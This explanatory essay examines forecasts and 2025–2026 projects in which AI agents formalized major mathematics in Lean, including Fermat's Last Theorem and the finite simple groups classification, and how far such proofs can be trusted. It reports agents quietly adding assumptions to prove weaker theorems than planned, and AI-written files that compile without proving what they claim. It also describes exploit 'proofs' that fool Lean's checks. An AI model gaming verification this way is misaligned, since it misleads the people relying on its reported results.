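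Uncertainty about the system's reliability has the opposite effect. Suppose a forecaster thinks p is equally likely to be 1.00 or 0.90. The average is 0.95, for which the table gives a 36% chance of a perfect score. But a system with p = 1.00 always gets a perfect score and one with p = 0.90 gets one 12% of the time, so the forecaster should say 56%. Someone who is unsure how good AI will be in 2027 should therefore give a perfect score a higher probability than the average reliability suggests.

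Some published proofs are wrong, and nobody can formalize a wrong proof without repairing it. If 2% of papers had errors beyond repair, a third of twenty-paper tests would include at least one paper that even a flawless system couldn't formalize. The judges could excuse that failure, and presumably would. The problem hardly arises with a 75% threshold.

Passing would also be weaker evidence than it sounds. A system with p = 0.86 would get 20 out of 20 about one time in twenty, so a perfect score would rule out only values of p below about 0.86 at the 95% confidence level.

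Manifold's rule is more lenient in another way, because it counts proofs rather than papers. If a paper contained ten proofs and a system had an independent 75% chance of formalizing each one, it would finish the whole paper only 6% of the time. The market could therefore resolve to yes while AI was still failing to complete most papers. In other respects the rule is stricter than the bet. It makes no exception for papers whose background is missing from the libraries, and the papers must be from 2029, so they may use mathematics that nobody has formalized yet.

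None of these wordings specifies how to check that a formal statement matches the original. Marcus and Brundage let their judges consult anyone and take months to decide, while the Manifold market's creator will decide alone.

### Probabilities on the platforms

The Metaculus question *Will an AI be able to take arbitrary proofs* covers the same task and has a deadline of the end of 2029. In December 2024, its 127 forecasters gave a median probability of 85% and a mean of 74.8%, so some of them must have been far below the median. By August 2026, the platform showed 95.8%, and the question was still open.

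| Question | Date | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus: arbitrary proofs before 2030 | December 2024 | 85% |
| Metaculus: same question | January 2025 | 90% |
| Metaculus: same question | August 2026 | 95.8% |
| Manifold: 75% of arXiv mathematics proofs in 2029 | September 2024 | 70% |
| Manifold: same question | May 2026 | 83% |

The rise on Metaculus cut the estimated chance of failure by almost three quarters, from 15% to about 4%. The number of forecasters grew only from 127 to 140 in twenty months, so the change probably came mostly from people who were already following the question.

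Part of the gap between the platforms in 2026 may come from how markets work. A trader who bought at 83% in May 2026 and was right would earn about 20% in total, or 5% a year, with play money tied up until the end of 2029. Even someone who believed the correct price was 95% would have little incentive to push it that high. The rest of the gap could come from the different criteria, or from the risk that the market's author judges the outcome in an unexpected way.

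Traders in related markets on the same page gave a 63% chance that by 2030 AI could autonomously prove theorems publishable in mathematics journals, compared with the 83% for formalization. They gave only a 60% chance that most mathematicians would rely on proof assistants before the end of 2040. Mathematicians could choose not to use an AI that can formalize nearly everything, and some traders may have been thinking of Wiedijk's explanation for the failure of QED, that formalizers gained little from their work.

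The computer scientist Jesper Cockx set a much shorter deadline in his Manifold market, *Will an AI be able to convert recent mathematical results*. For it to resolve to yes, an AI had to translate and verify at least five results by the start of 2025. The results had to date from 2010 or later and could not already have been verified in a proof assistant. The AI could have no human input except the mathematics itself, for example a PDF of the paper. It could use existing libraries for well-known background, but not for anything that the paper itself proved. In September 2024 the market stood at 15%.

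Five results is a very low bar for coverage. A system that could formalize only 1% of papers would have a 97% chance of at least five successes if run on a thousand of them. The deadline and the ban on human help made the test hard, and somebody also had to make the attempt. One trader thought that an organization could do it within the year if it tried, and that the main obstacle was that nobody had trained a large model seriously on a proof assistant. GPT models could write some Lean but handled it less well than JavaScript, because their training data contained far less of it. They also wrote Lean without access to the current goal, which changes with every tactic. The trader pointed to Sagredo, an experimental tool that gave GPT-4 the goal and any error messages after each attempt, as a sign of how much improving the software around the model could help.

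If the trader was right, the ability might have existed in principle while the market still resolved to no. The Marcus–Brundage rules avoid this problem by letting the judges count a task as feasible even if no system has attempted it, but the judges then have to guess whether a system could do it.

The 15% forecast in Cockx's market is compatible with the 85% forecast on Metaculus three months later. Someone who held both views would have expected AI to go from failing on five chosen papers to handling arbitrary ones within about five years. They would have needed a reason to expect a jump, and Kontorovich's growth model shows why a jump matters more than the steady progress before it.

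### Surveys of AI researchers

Three large surveys, led by Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts, asked machine-learning researchers when AI would reach various milestones, none of which was formalization. In the 2016 survey, 352 of the 1,634 authors contacted from two leading conferences responded (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, 2017). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the 2022 survey, which had 738 participants, and the 2023 survey, which had 2,778. These two surveys counted a task as "feasible" if one of the best-resourced labs could do it in less than a year if it chose to.

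The closest milestone is proving theorems, which *Thousands of AI Authors* labels "publishable math theorems". *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which covers another survey of machine-learning researchers, gives a full wording. AI would have to "routinely and autonomously prove mathematical theorems that are publishable in top mathematics journals today", and would also have to come up with the theorems. This is harder than formalization because the system has to find the proofs itself and use some judgment in choosing what to prove, but it is easier in that the proofs can be in ordinary English.

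The surveys also included a milestone for performing as well as the best human entrants in the Putnam competition, an undergraduate contest whose problems are very hard but have known solutions. The problems are short and self-contained, so solving them requires little of the background that makes research papers hard to formalize, and the milestone doesn't require formal proofs. The later surveys added a milestone for the Millennium Prize, which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers for solving any of seven famous problems. AI would need to solve only one, so this milestone has little to do with routinely formalizing research papers.

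In 2023, participants gave 33 of the 39 tasks at least a 50% chance of being feasible within ten years. Grace and colleagues plotted the Putnam among the tasks expected by roughly 2035. They put publishable theorems, the Millennium Prize and the automation of surgery on a separate long-range chart.

The surveys do give a latest date for formalization, if respondents were consistent. They asked about "high-level machine intelligence", which arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Formalizing papers is a task, so it can't come later. These were the years by which the combined forecasts gave each outcome a 50% chance:

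| Survey | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

A respondent who expected machines to do everything by 2047 could have expected formalization in 2028 or in 2046, so 2047 is only a loose upper limit for formalization. A little over a year after the last survey, Metaculus forecasters gave formalization before 2030 an 85% chance, which didn't contradict the survey.

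The table also shows how much wording can affect forecasts. The two columns describe nearly the same event, but their dates are between 69 and 104 years apart. Part of the difference may come from earlier questions, because respondents asked about occupations had first considered truck drivers, surgeons and other specific jobs. In 2023, people asked for the chance of high-level machine intelligence by given years gave answers that implied a 50% chance within 34 years, compared with 17 years for those asked to name the year for a given chance. Answers to a survey question about formalizing "arbitrary" proofs would probably have depended at least as much on how it was asked.

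Experts have also tended to predict advances in AI's mathematical ability too late. In September 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute found that domain experts and superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, had underestimated AI progress on three benchmarks, according to its report *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. One was MATH, a collection of competition problems. MATH checks whether final answers are right, so it is more relevant to the Putnam milestone than to formalization.

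## What did AI systems formalize in 2025 and 2026?

In September 2025, the start-up Math, Inc. announced that its AI system, Gauss, had finished a formalization that Kontorovich and Tao proposed in January 2024. Gauss worked from a plan that mathematicians wrote for it. Fourteen months later, AI systems had formalized the longest proof in mathematics and a 7,500-page reference work, and were writing most of the missing background themselves.

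### Gauss: from a human plan to the paper alone

Kontorovich and Tao's target was the strong prime number theorem. The ordinary theorem says that the number of primes up to x, written π(x), is close to x/ln x when x is large. The strong version also limits how far off the estimate can be:

π(x) = Li(x) + O(x exp(−c√(ln x)))

Here Li(x) is the integral of 1/ln t from 2 to x, and c is a positive constant. After eighteen months, volunteers had made only partial progress, mainly because Mathlib lacked much of the complex analysis they needed. Gauss took about three weeks and wrote roughly 25,000 lines of Lean, with more than 1,000 theorems and definitions. Experts had to write out the argument in small steps in ordinary language and give Gauss high-level guidance. Gauss was close to the assistant that Tao had expected by about 2029.

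Math, Inc. then turned to Viazovska's work on sphere packing. Henry Cohn and Noam Elkies had shown that finding a single function with the right properties would settle how densely spheres can be packed in a given dimension. In 2016 Viazovska built such a function for eight dimensions from modular forms, which are highly symmetric functions. She and four colleagues then did the same for 24 dimensions in a week.

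According to Scientific American's *What happens when AI starts checking mathematicians’ work*, Sidharth Hariharan, then a master's student at Imperial College London, met Viazovska in 2023 and started a project with her to formalize the eight-dimensional proof. Their team split it into small tasks and put them online in June 2025 for volunteers to claim. That autumn, Math, Inc. told the team that Gauss had formalized some smaller parts, then stopped communicating while it worked on the system. In early 2026, the company tested Gauss on the whole eight-dimensional proof. Gauss formalized all of it, which surprised even Auguste Poiroux, who had helped launch the company.

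It is hard to say how much credit Gauss deserves for formalizing the eight-dimensional proof, since Hariharan's team had already spent two years on the plan and some of the code. The 24-dimensional proof is better evidence of what Gauss can do alone. Poiroux says that Gauss was given the paper and "nothing else". It produced around 120,000 lines of Lean, or about 7,000 for each of the paper's 17 pages in the *Annals of Mathematics*. The code has since passed verification. Gauss did have the advantage of having just formalized the eight-dimensional proof, which the 24-dimensional argument closely follows.

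Poiroux also told Scientific American that in many areas Gauss could not formalize proofs at all, because Lean still lacked the building blocks. Kontorovich made the same objection, which Poiroux had good reason to play down.

Other groups tried to produce the building blocks in bulk by having AI formalize textbooks. *Prove2Me* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports, in its review of such projects, that one swarm of agents formalized a 500-page graduate textbook on combinatorics in about a week. It puts the largest efforts at tens of thousands of agents and a five-figure budget per project. But the additional code was not always usable. In May 2026 Meta claimed to have formalized 26 textbooks, but *Transformation*, Quanta Magazine's weekly column on AI and mathematics, called the result "riddled with errors".

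### Fermat's Last Theorem

Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Buzzard's five-year plan covered only part of the proof. In August 2026 a small team at Anthropic used agents running its Claude model to try to formalize the whole proof, down to the axioms. Tianyi Peng of Anthropic, whose group at Columbia University builds formalization tools, led the attempt.

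The agents followed Wiles's argument in a simplified account by Henri Darmon, Fred Diamond and Richard Taylor. It is a proof by contradiction. Suppose that aᵖ + bᵖ = cᵖ for some prime p of at least 5. From these numbers one can write down an elliptic curve, called the Frey curve:

y² = x(x − aᵖ)(x + bᵖ)

A theorem of Barry Mazur shows that an algebraic object attached to the curve, its mod p representation, cannot be broken into smaller pieces. Wiles shows that the curve is modular, meaning its arithmetic matches that of a modular form. He starts from the Langlands–Tunnell theorem, which covers the prime 3, switches to the prime 5 in cases where 3 does not work, and then uses a "lifting" argument that he completed with Taylor. A theorem of Kenneth Ribet then implies that there is also a matching modular form of weight 2 and level 2. No such form exists, so the numbers a, b and c cannot exist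 either.

Each of the named theorems has its own research literature, and Mathlib contained almost none of it. The agents therefore had to define and develop modular curves, their Jacobians, Hecke algebras and much else before they could state the main steps. They proved the deep theorems only in the special cases needed for the argument.

The first attempts failed. As Anthropic tells it, the agents had some early success but soon lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. DAPLab, the Columbia lab to which Peng belongs, adds that they duplicated one another's work. (The failed attempts were not a complete waste, since they contributed about 7% of the final proof's lines, not counting boilerplate.)

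The usual way to divide up a Lean project is to write the files with placeholders, marked "sorry", where proofs are missing, and have agents fill them in. Chen and colleagues give two reasons why this does not scale. Whenever someone changes a lemma, Lean has to recompile every file that depends on it, which can take a very long time in a large library. Agents that edit the same files also interfere with one another, so the work is hard to split into independent pieces.

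### What Prove2Me changed

The Anthropic team switched to Prove2Me, an open platform that Peng had designed with Shuze Chen, Xiaoyang Lu, Kunal Marwaha and Henry Yuen. Its main design decision is to store the statement of a theorem separately from its proofs. Nobody can change a published statement. The platform accepts a proof file only if it proves exactly that statement, with no placeholders or new axioms. Anyone who thinks a statement is false can submit a proof of its negation.

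Chen and colleagues illustrate this with a theorem that Hao Huang proved in 2019. Take all strings of n zeros and ones, and call two strings neighbours if they differ in one place. If a set S contains more than half of the strings, then some string in S has at least √n neighbours in S. With n = 4, for example, any nine of the sixteen strings include one that has at least two of the others as neighbours. The proof combines three facts:

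1. There is a symmetric matrix with entries −1, 0 and 1 that records which strings are neighbours, and half of its eigenvalues are √n and the other half −√n.
2. If we keep only the rows and columns that belong to S, the largest eigenvalue is still at least √n. This follows from a classical result, Cauchy's interlacing theorem, because S contains more than half of the strings.
3. The largest eigenvalue of such a matrix is never greater than the largest number of neighbours that any string in S has within S.

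On Prove2Me, an agent can publish the statements of these three facts without proofs and submit a "proof-sketch", a proof of Huang's theorem that assumes them. Lean can check the proof-sketch before anyone has proved the facts, and three other agents can then work on them at the same time. If an agent later finds a shorter proof of the third fact, nothing else has to recompile, because the proof of Huang's theorem depends only on that fact's statement.

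The agents in the Fermat run shared an external memory, a graph in which each statement was a "card" linked to the cards it depended on. An agent that had lost track of the work could look up which statements were still open. Each card also had a description in ordinary language, so agents could search for results that others had already proved.

### Eleven days in August

The run began early on August 7, 2026. People wrote one line of Lean, the statement of the theorem, and after that wrote no Lean or mathematics. Peng occasionally set priorities, with messages such as "Jacobian as a scheme sounds high priority". The agents also built on human work. They used Mathlib, used the blueprint of Buzzard's project for the opening steps, and adapted 106 files from that project and an earlier one on a special case of the theorem.

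The agents broke the goal into smaller statements, then broke those down further. Before anyone worked on a new statement, other agents usually checked that it was true as written. A false statement could not have led to a false proof of the theorem, because the statement itself could not have been proved. But agents might have spent days trying to prove it, or built other work on it.

Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, a day-by-day account of the run, shows that this checking mattered but was fallible. On the last evening, an agent objected to a lemma that a reviewing agent had already passed. The lemma assumed that if two maps into a certain kind of geometric object agree after multiplication by r, they must be equal. But different maps can agree after multiplication, just as 1 and 7 are different hours on a twelve-hour clock but both give 2 when doubled. The lemma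 was therefore false, and the reviewer withdrew its approval about an hour and a half before the proof was finished. That morning, another false lemma had passed one review before a second agent found a counterexample by computing a case that the first had only argued about.

The agents then wrote Lean proofs of the accepted statements, and the platform compiled each one against the cards directly below it. They had proved about 2,100 theorems by the second day and more than 10,000 by the sixth. Their forecasts of their own progress were much too pessimistic. On the morning of the fifth day, they estimated in their shared plan that the rest of Mazur's theorem would take one to three weeks, and they finished it that evening. On the tenth day, an agent took two hours and sixteen minutes to finish a step that they had estimated would take "weeks", mostly because it found that one of its earlier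 proofs already contained the hard part.

An agent proved the last open statement at 10 p.m. on August 17. Ribet's theorem, the lifting argument and Fermat's Last Theorem all depended on it, and the platform marked them proved within seconds.

This check was incomplete because Prove2Me had compiled each card separately. Two cards whose proofs relied on each other would both pass, although neither had been proved. The team therefore recompiled all 29,511 cards outside the platform the next morning, and a day later built them as a single Lean project that uses only Lean's three standard axioms. The same build derives Mathlib's statement of Fermat's Last Theorem from the result. Two outside tools also accepted the proof, one of them an independent version of the kernel.

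The finished proof has about 13 million lines, more than five times as many as Mathlib. The agents proved 30,300 theorems, of which the final proof uses about 29,500. They ran on a general-purpose model, which produced about six billion output tokens (the chunks of text that language models read and write), or roughly 200,000 for each theorem used. In November, Quanta Magazine reported Anthropic's announcement that the same job now took 30 hours instead of 11 days, almost nine times as fast. This was probably a less demanding test than the first run, because a complete formal proof had been public for two months by then, but the speed-up is still large.

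### The classification of finite simple groups

A group is a collection of symmetries, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. Every finite group breaks down into simple groups, somewhat as a whole number breaks down into primes. The classification lists all the finite simple groups: the cyclic groups of prime order, the alternating groups, sixteen infinite families of "Lie type", and 26 exceptions called sporadic groups. The largest sporadic group, the Monster, has about 8 × 10⁵³ elements. The hardest part is proving that the list is complete. The original proof fills about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by roughly a hundred mathematicians.

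A team based at Tsinghua University started formalizing the classification of finite simple groups in January 2026, using an AI workflow called FormaTheoria. By August 2 it had formalized four of the theorems that the classification needs, turning 1,037 pages of books and papers into about 994,000 lines of code. The first, the Feit–Thompson theorem, says that every finite group with an odd number of elements is solvable, meaning it breaks down entirely into cyclic groups of prime order. Fifteen people had spent six years formalizing that theorem by hand, according to 韩 (2026), in *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程*. The proof of the fourth, the Bender–Suzuki theorem, depends on a network of 30,298 statements whose longest chain of dependencies has 458 levels.

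The team had to write definitions for this project too. According to *FormaTheoria* (2026), stating the Feit–Thompson theorem takes only concepts already in Mathlib. Stating the Bender–Suzuki theorem requires three families of matrix groups, two of which the team had to construct.

In an article published on September 3, team member Zhou Yuan said that a full formalization of the classification was still a huge distance away. Less than eight weeks later, the company Axiom Math announced one. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that the company's engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of agents for 24 days, and that the result has about 43.1 million lines.

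The most detailed account of those 24 days is 机器之心's *数十agent，24天挑战数学界巨型工程，还揪出40年前漏洞* (2026). On October 1, Axiom opened a chat channel for the project and drew up a plan with 108 milestones and about 380 specific tasks. The first agents claimed tasks the next day. Some split theorems into parts, while others searched for existing results, wrote proofs or reviewed statements. An agent that needed an unproved theorem could pass it to another agent. The agents reused about 1.2 million lines from Qiuzhen-CFSG, which appears to be the Tsinghua team's code, since several of that team's members belong to Tsinghua's Qiuzhen College.

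An early problem was that agents proved theorems slightly different from the planned ones. An agent asked to show that every group of some kind has a property would add an assumption, prove the property only for groups that satisfy it, and leave the assumption unproved. Lean accepted the proof because the weaker theorem was true. Axiom had to delete tens of thousands of lines built on such assumptions. An agent could not have done this to a published statement on Prove2Me, where a proof must match the statement exactly.

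By October 10 the agents had constructed the Monster and proved that it is simple. Three days later the project nearly stalled. Dozens of agents were still writing code, but in a day they completed only one stage of the proof. The remaining tasks were so large that the agents could keep proving new lemmas without getting measurably closer to the goal. Axiom used much the same remedy that had rescued the Fermat run. It split the tasks into smaller ones and required agents to explain how their lemmas would combine to give the intended result.

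People had a larger part in this project than in the Fermat run. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* (Cureton, Ilin and colleagues) lists 31 contributors, eight of them for mathematics. One is Bhavik Mehta, who had also worked on the Liquid Tensor Experiment. If all 31 had worked all 24 days, the total would be 744 person-days, or about three working years. At Hales's old rate of a week per page, formalizing 15,000 pages would take around 300 years. This comparison leaves out the effort of building Axiom's system, but even with a large allowance for that, the total would still be below 300 years.

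### The gap in the Unbalanced Group Theorem

Most of the errors found in the published proofs were trivial, such as misprints, mistakes in tables and forgotten assumptions. Axiom counts 34 "noteworthy deviations" from the published record that it had to resolve. One involved a lemma in Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith's 1,221-page work, which filled the last major gap in the classification in 2004. The lemma equates two quantities, but agents found a small group for which one of them is 1 instead of the required 2. Replacing the equation with an inequality made the lemma true, but a later argument relied on the equation, so the team also had to extend an earlier part of the proof to cover the affected cases.

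The most serious problem was in the proof of the Unbalanced Group Theorem, which John Walter published in 1986. Cook (2026), in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem*, gives the definitions. For a finite group G, let O(G) be its largest normal subgroup with an odd number of elements. If G is the group of six symmetries of an equilateral triangle, for example, O(G) consists of the three rotations. An involution is an element t that is not the identity but gives the identity when applied twice, such as a reflection. Its centralizer, C(t), is the set of elements that commute with it. G is unbalanced if, for some involution t,

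O(C(t)) is not contained in O(G)

In the triangle group, only the identity and t commute with a reflection t, so O(C(t)) contains just the identity and the group is balanced. The theorem classifies the unbalanced groups, and the proof of the whole classification depends on this theorem.

Walter's argument assumed that if you take a group in a certain family of simple groups and an involution acting on it, the simple groups inside the involution's centralizer also belong to that family. The agents found a counterexample in PSL₂(49), a group of 2 × 2 matrices whose entries come from the field with 49 elements. Raising every element of that field to the seventh power is a symmetry, and doing it twice changes nothing because x⁴⁹ = x, so it is an involution. It fixes only the elements of the smaller field with seven elements, so the matrices with entries from that field commute with it. They form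 PSL₂(7), which is not in Walter's family.

The theorem was still true, but one step of its proof needed a new justification. Axiom consulted two experts on the classification, Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon, and a theory that Solomon had published in 1976 provided an idea for another route. The agents then found and formalized a new theorem, "Preservation of simple tops", which shows that under certain conditions the relevant simple groups are preserved when one passes between particular subgroups. A 35-page paper includes both the new theorem and the repaired proof.

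In this case formalization took new mathematics, so a system that could only translate would have got stuck. The formalization may have needed less new mathematics than it used, because after the project Axiom's mathematicians found a shorter argument that uses the original methods and doesn't need the new theorem. The repair also depended on being able to ask Lyons and Solomon, and a formalizer working on an obscure paper from 1986 might have no one to ask.

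### A library instead of a theorem

On November 4, Axiom released a formalization of the Stacks Project, an open reference work on algebraic geometry that Johan de Jong of Columbia University started in 2005. The original is about 7,500 pages long, and the Lean version has about 16 million lines. Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* points out that the formalization's value lies in thousands of definitions and lemmas that other proofs can import, whereas the classification is organized around a single theorem. Missing definitions had been most of the difficulty in algebraic geometry, among other areas. A modern proof in the field may use a long chain of results about schemes, sheaves and cohomology before its own argument begins.

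The Stacks Project is an unusually good text to formalize. It proves every theorem, states every assumption, and uses permanent four-character tags to cite the exact result behind each step. These citations in effect form a dependency graph, which mathematicians had spent twenty years writing. The papers behind the classification were much worse in this respect, and ordinary journal articles are probably somewhere in between.

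Swarms of agents translated and proved the results in parallel, and people have started to review the code. Axiom keeps it in two parts. A person has compared the first with the original text and brought it up to Mathlib's standards. The second is agent-written code that nobody has yet reviewed in that way. Lean checks the proofs in both. Within about two weeks of announcing the classification, the company also released formalizations of seven chapters of a textbook on cluster algebras and of the Weil conjectures, which are famous results about counting solutions of equations over finite fields.

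### Lines per day, and what the runs cost

| Project | Source text | Lines of formal proof | Days | Lines per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liquid Tensor Experiment (by hand) | Scholze's proof | 90,967 | 586 | 155 |
| Strong prime number theorem | experts' outline | 25,000 | about 21 | 1,200 |
| Sphere packing, 24 dimensions | one 17-page paper | 120,000 | – | – |
| FormaTheoria, four theorems | 1,037 pages | 994,000 | 192 | 5,200 |
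| Fermat's Last Theorem | Wiles's proof and its background | 13 million | 11 | 1.2 million |
| Classification of finite simple groups | about 15,000 pages | 43.1 million | 24 | 1.8 million |
| Stacks Project | about 7,500 pages | 16 million | – | – |

By this measure, the Fermat agents worked about 7,600 times as fast as the volunteers of the Liquid Tensor Experiment, and the classification run was about 50% faster than the Fermat run. Neither ratio means much, because the line counts are inflated. About 2.5 million of the 13 million lines in the Fermat proof are boilerplate that software generated, and Anthropic reports an estimate by Claude that a fifth of the lines in the proof files are word-for-word copies of material elsewhere in the project. Each card had its own separate proof, so an agent that needed a small lemma often wrote it again. Cleaning this up would improve the proof but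 lower the daily rate. The figure for the classification also includes the 1.2 million lines that Axiom reused.

Counting theorems is not much better. The Fermat proof has 29,511 theorems with their own cards, or about 2,700 a day. Including the roughly 533,000 small lemmas inside the proof files raises the rate to about 51,000 a day. Line counts are also a poor guide to the length of the source. Wiles's main paper has 129 pages according to Anthropic, so the Fermat proof has 100,000 lines of formal proof per page, compared with about 2,900 for the classification and 2,100 for the Stacks Project. Most of the difference is background that Wiles could cite but the agents had to formalize.

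The amount of code a run produces can be a misleading measure of its progress. The clearest example is October 13, a bad day for the classification run that would have looked good by that measure. The time it takes to reach a fixed target is a better measure, so the drop from 11 days to 30 hours for Fermat's Last Theorem is more informative than any of the daily rates.

At an assumed price of $25 per million output tokens, the six billion tokens of the Fermat run would cost roughly $150,000, plus the cost of the text that the agents read. This is a lot for one theorem, although the theorem needed an extraordinary amount of background. The twenty work-years spent on the Kepler conjecture must have cost far more.

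A smaller experiment suggests that individuals can already afford to formalize some well-known theorems. Anthropic researchers used three personal subscriptions to Claude Max, a consumer plan, to formalize Vinogradov's three primes theorem, which says that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes. The agents worked together entirely through Prove2Me and finished in three days. If each subscription cost $200 a month, the total would be $600 for a full month, or $60 for the three days alone. As with Urban's $100 topology textbook, the computing may have cost the company much more. The researchers were also experts using a platform designed by a colleague, and they chose a theorem from a well-understood part of number theory.

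Vinogradov's theorem covers only sufficiently large odd numbers, without specifying how large they must be. In 2013, Harald Helfgott of France's National Center for Scientific Research announced a proof that every odd number greater than 5 is the sum of three primes. The proof had some problems at first, and with the repairs it grew to more than 500 pages. According to Quanta Magazine, a formal verification of the proof was complete by November 10, 2026.

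## Can a formal proof written by AI be trusted and reused?

Nobody is likely to read the 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. A mathematician who wants to use such a proof has to rely on Lean, whose kernel confirms only that a formal statement follows from Lean's axioms. The axioms could be inconsistent, the formal statement could differ from the intended theorem, or the kernel could have a bug. Even a proof without these problems may not be useful to anyone else.

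The axioms are the least worrying part. Mathematicians usually learn set theory as the foundation of their subject, while Lean uses type theory. Russell's paradox concerns the set of all sets that don't contain themselves, and in type theory, writing down such a set is a syntax error. Hales finds some reassurance in a 1997 paper by Benjamin Werner, who translated standard set theory into a type theory like Lean's. Werner also translated a version of that type theory back into set theory, with extra axioms for the existence of very large sets called inaccessible cardinals.

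Bresolin and Mamino (2026), in *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, state that Lean's logic is consistent if and only if standard set theory with infinitely many inaccessible cardinals is. They also show that both systems prove the same theorems of second-order arithmetic, which deals with whole numbers and sets of whole numbers. A mathematician who trusts set theory and the modest addition of these cardinals therefore has little reason to distrust Lean's logic, though the software could still implement that logic incorrectly.

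Buzzard covered the other problems in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the blog he runs. He suggests asking four questions about a Lean project, particularly one that AI wrote:

1. Does the formal statement match the theorem in the paper?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove that statement?
4. Does the proof exploit a bug in Lean's kernel?

### Is it the right statement?

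As an example of a mismatch, Buzzard gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that Lean accepts as a statement:

`∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n`

In Lean the natural numbers include 0, so a = b = c = 0 is a counterexample. This mistake is fairly harmless, because the statement is false and no proof of it will compile. A statement that is true but too weak is worse.

Suppose someone wants to formalize the twin prime conjecture, which says that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2, and writes this (an invented example):

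`∀ N : ℕ, ∃ p q : ℕ, N < p ∧ N < q ∧ p ≠ q ∧ p.Prime ∧ q.Prime ∧ p - q ≤ 2`

This looks like the claim that beyond every N there are two different primes at most 2 apart. But in Lean, subtracting natural numbers never gives a result below zero. So 101 − 1009 is 0, which is at most 2, and any two primes beyond N satisfy the statement if the smaller comes first. Euclid's theorem that there are infinitely many primes is enough to prove it, and Lean would correctly accept the proof even though it shows nothing about twin primes.

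More automated checking doesn't show whether a proof establishes what it appears to. For *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not*, Sonny made several small misleading files and ran them through Lean's own kernel and an independent one. Both kernels accepted two proofs that 2 + 2 = 5, one in a number system whose only number is 0 and one with a redefined plus sign, as well as a proof that 1 is prime under a faulty definition. Someone had to read the statements and definitions to see what was wrong.

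Checking the formal statement of a research theorem can take a lot of reading. Buzzard mentions a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, that relies on over 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib. The statement of the classification of finite simple groups imports more than 250,000 lines from Tau Ceti, an AI-written library, and about 5,600 of those lines contain the definitions that matter to the statement. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups.

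He thinks the strongest evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. The proof is good evidence against missing groups, because the theorem says that every finite simple group is on the list. If a faulty definition had put some other group in the Monster's place, the real Monster would be missing and the theorem would be false. But if a definition were too broad and let in extra groups, the theorem would be weaker and easier to prove, and the proof wouldn't expose the mistake.

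For around 38 of the roughly 290 results that OpenAI published with Lean code in October 2026, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is the paper's Corollary 5.4. OpenAI never said that the code proved the conjecture, though a reader who knew only that the paper came with Lean code could easily assume that it did.

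Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* describes how the AI agents that write the site used Buzzard's questions to check their own 26 Lean files. Six kernels accepted every file, but thirteen statements on the site went beyond what the files proved. The agents left another twenty possible mismatches to check later.

### Does the code prove it?

Compiling the code can be hard. When Buzzard tried to compile Anthropic's Fermat proof, his machine quickly ran out of memory. He told Anthropic that he couldn't make any claims about the proof until he had seen it compile, so the company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and the proof compiled there. He ran the code in a sandbox, an isolated environment, because AI-written code could in theory delete his files. Code can also stop compiling under newer releases of Lean, as two of Artificial Wasteland's files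 did.

Code can also compile without proving what it appears to prove. The author may have left a "sorry" in place of part of the proof, or added an axiom that assumes the hard part. Lean has a command that lists the axioms a theorem depends on, which reveals both problems. Most mathematics in Lean needs only three axioms: that equivalent statements are equal, that related objects become equal when grouped into classes, and the axiom of choice. Any other axiom on the list needs an explanation.

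In *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, for example, the security company Trail of Bits reports finding a very short "proof" of the theorem that got Lean's blue check marks in the editor. It used a function that cuts a piece out of a string of text. If the piece starts at an extremely large position, the function's logical definition gives an empty string, but the compiled version returned the whole string. Lean could therefore prove by ordinary evaluation that the piece was empty, and by running compiled code that it wasn't. The "proof" derived Fermat's Last Theorem from this contradiction, since any statement follows from a contradiction.

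The kernel was not at fault. A proof that runs compiled code this way assumes that the compiler is correct, and Lean records that assumption as an extra axiom, which appeared in the list. The result is a reason to distrust proofs that depend on compiled code and not to rely on the check marks alone. It doesn't affect Anthropic's proof, which uses only the three standard axioms. Lean's developers merged a fix for the memory problem about three hours after the report and corrected the remaining mismatch within five days.

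Listing the axioms can fail to expose deliberately misleading code. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* points out that a Lean file can redefine Lean's own syntax, so a line that looks like a theorem declaration does something else. An AI system may also produce a misleading file without anyone intending it. In the Zulip Chat Archive in May 2025, Jason Rute discussed faulty DeepSeek prover output that had passed the editor, the build and a separate checker. It passed because Lean never recorded the theorem, so the checker had nothing to reject.

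The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* treats unreviewed AI-written proofs as potentially malicious and recommends checking them with the comparator tool. The user writes the intended statement in their own file. Comparator then builds the AI's code in a sandbox, extracts the proof, replays it in Lean's kernel, and checks that it proves exactly the user's statement. According to the documentation, the result can be trusted only if the user's statement is correct and the sandbox is secure. Someone still has to read the statement, but they don't have to read the AI's code to find out what it proves.

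### Is the kernel sound?

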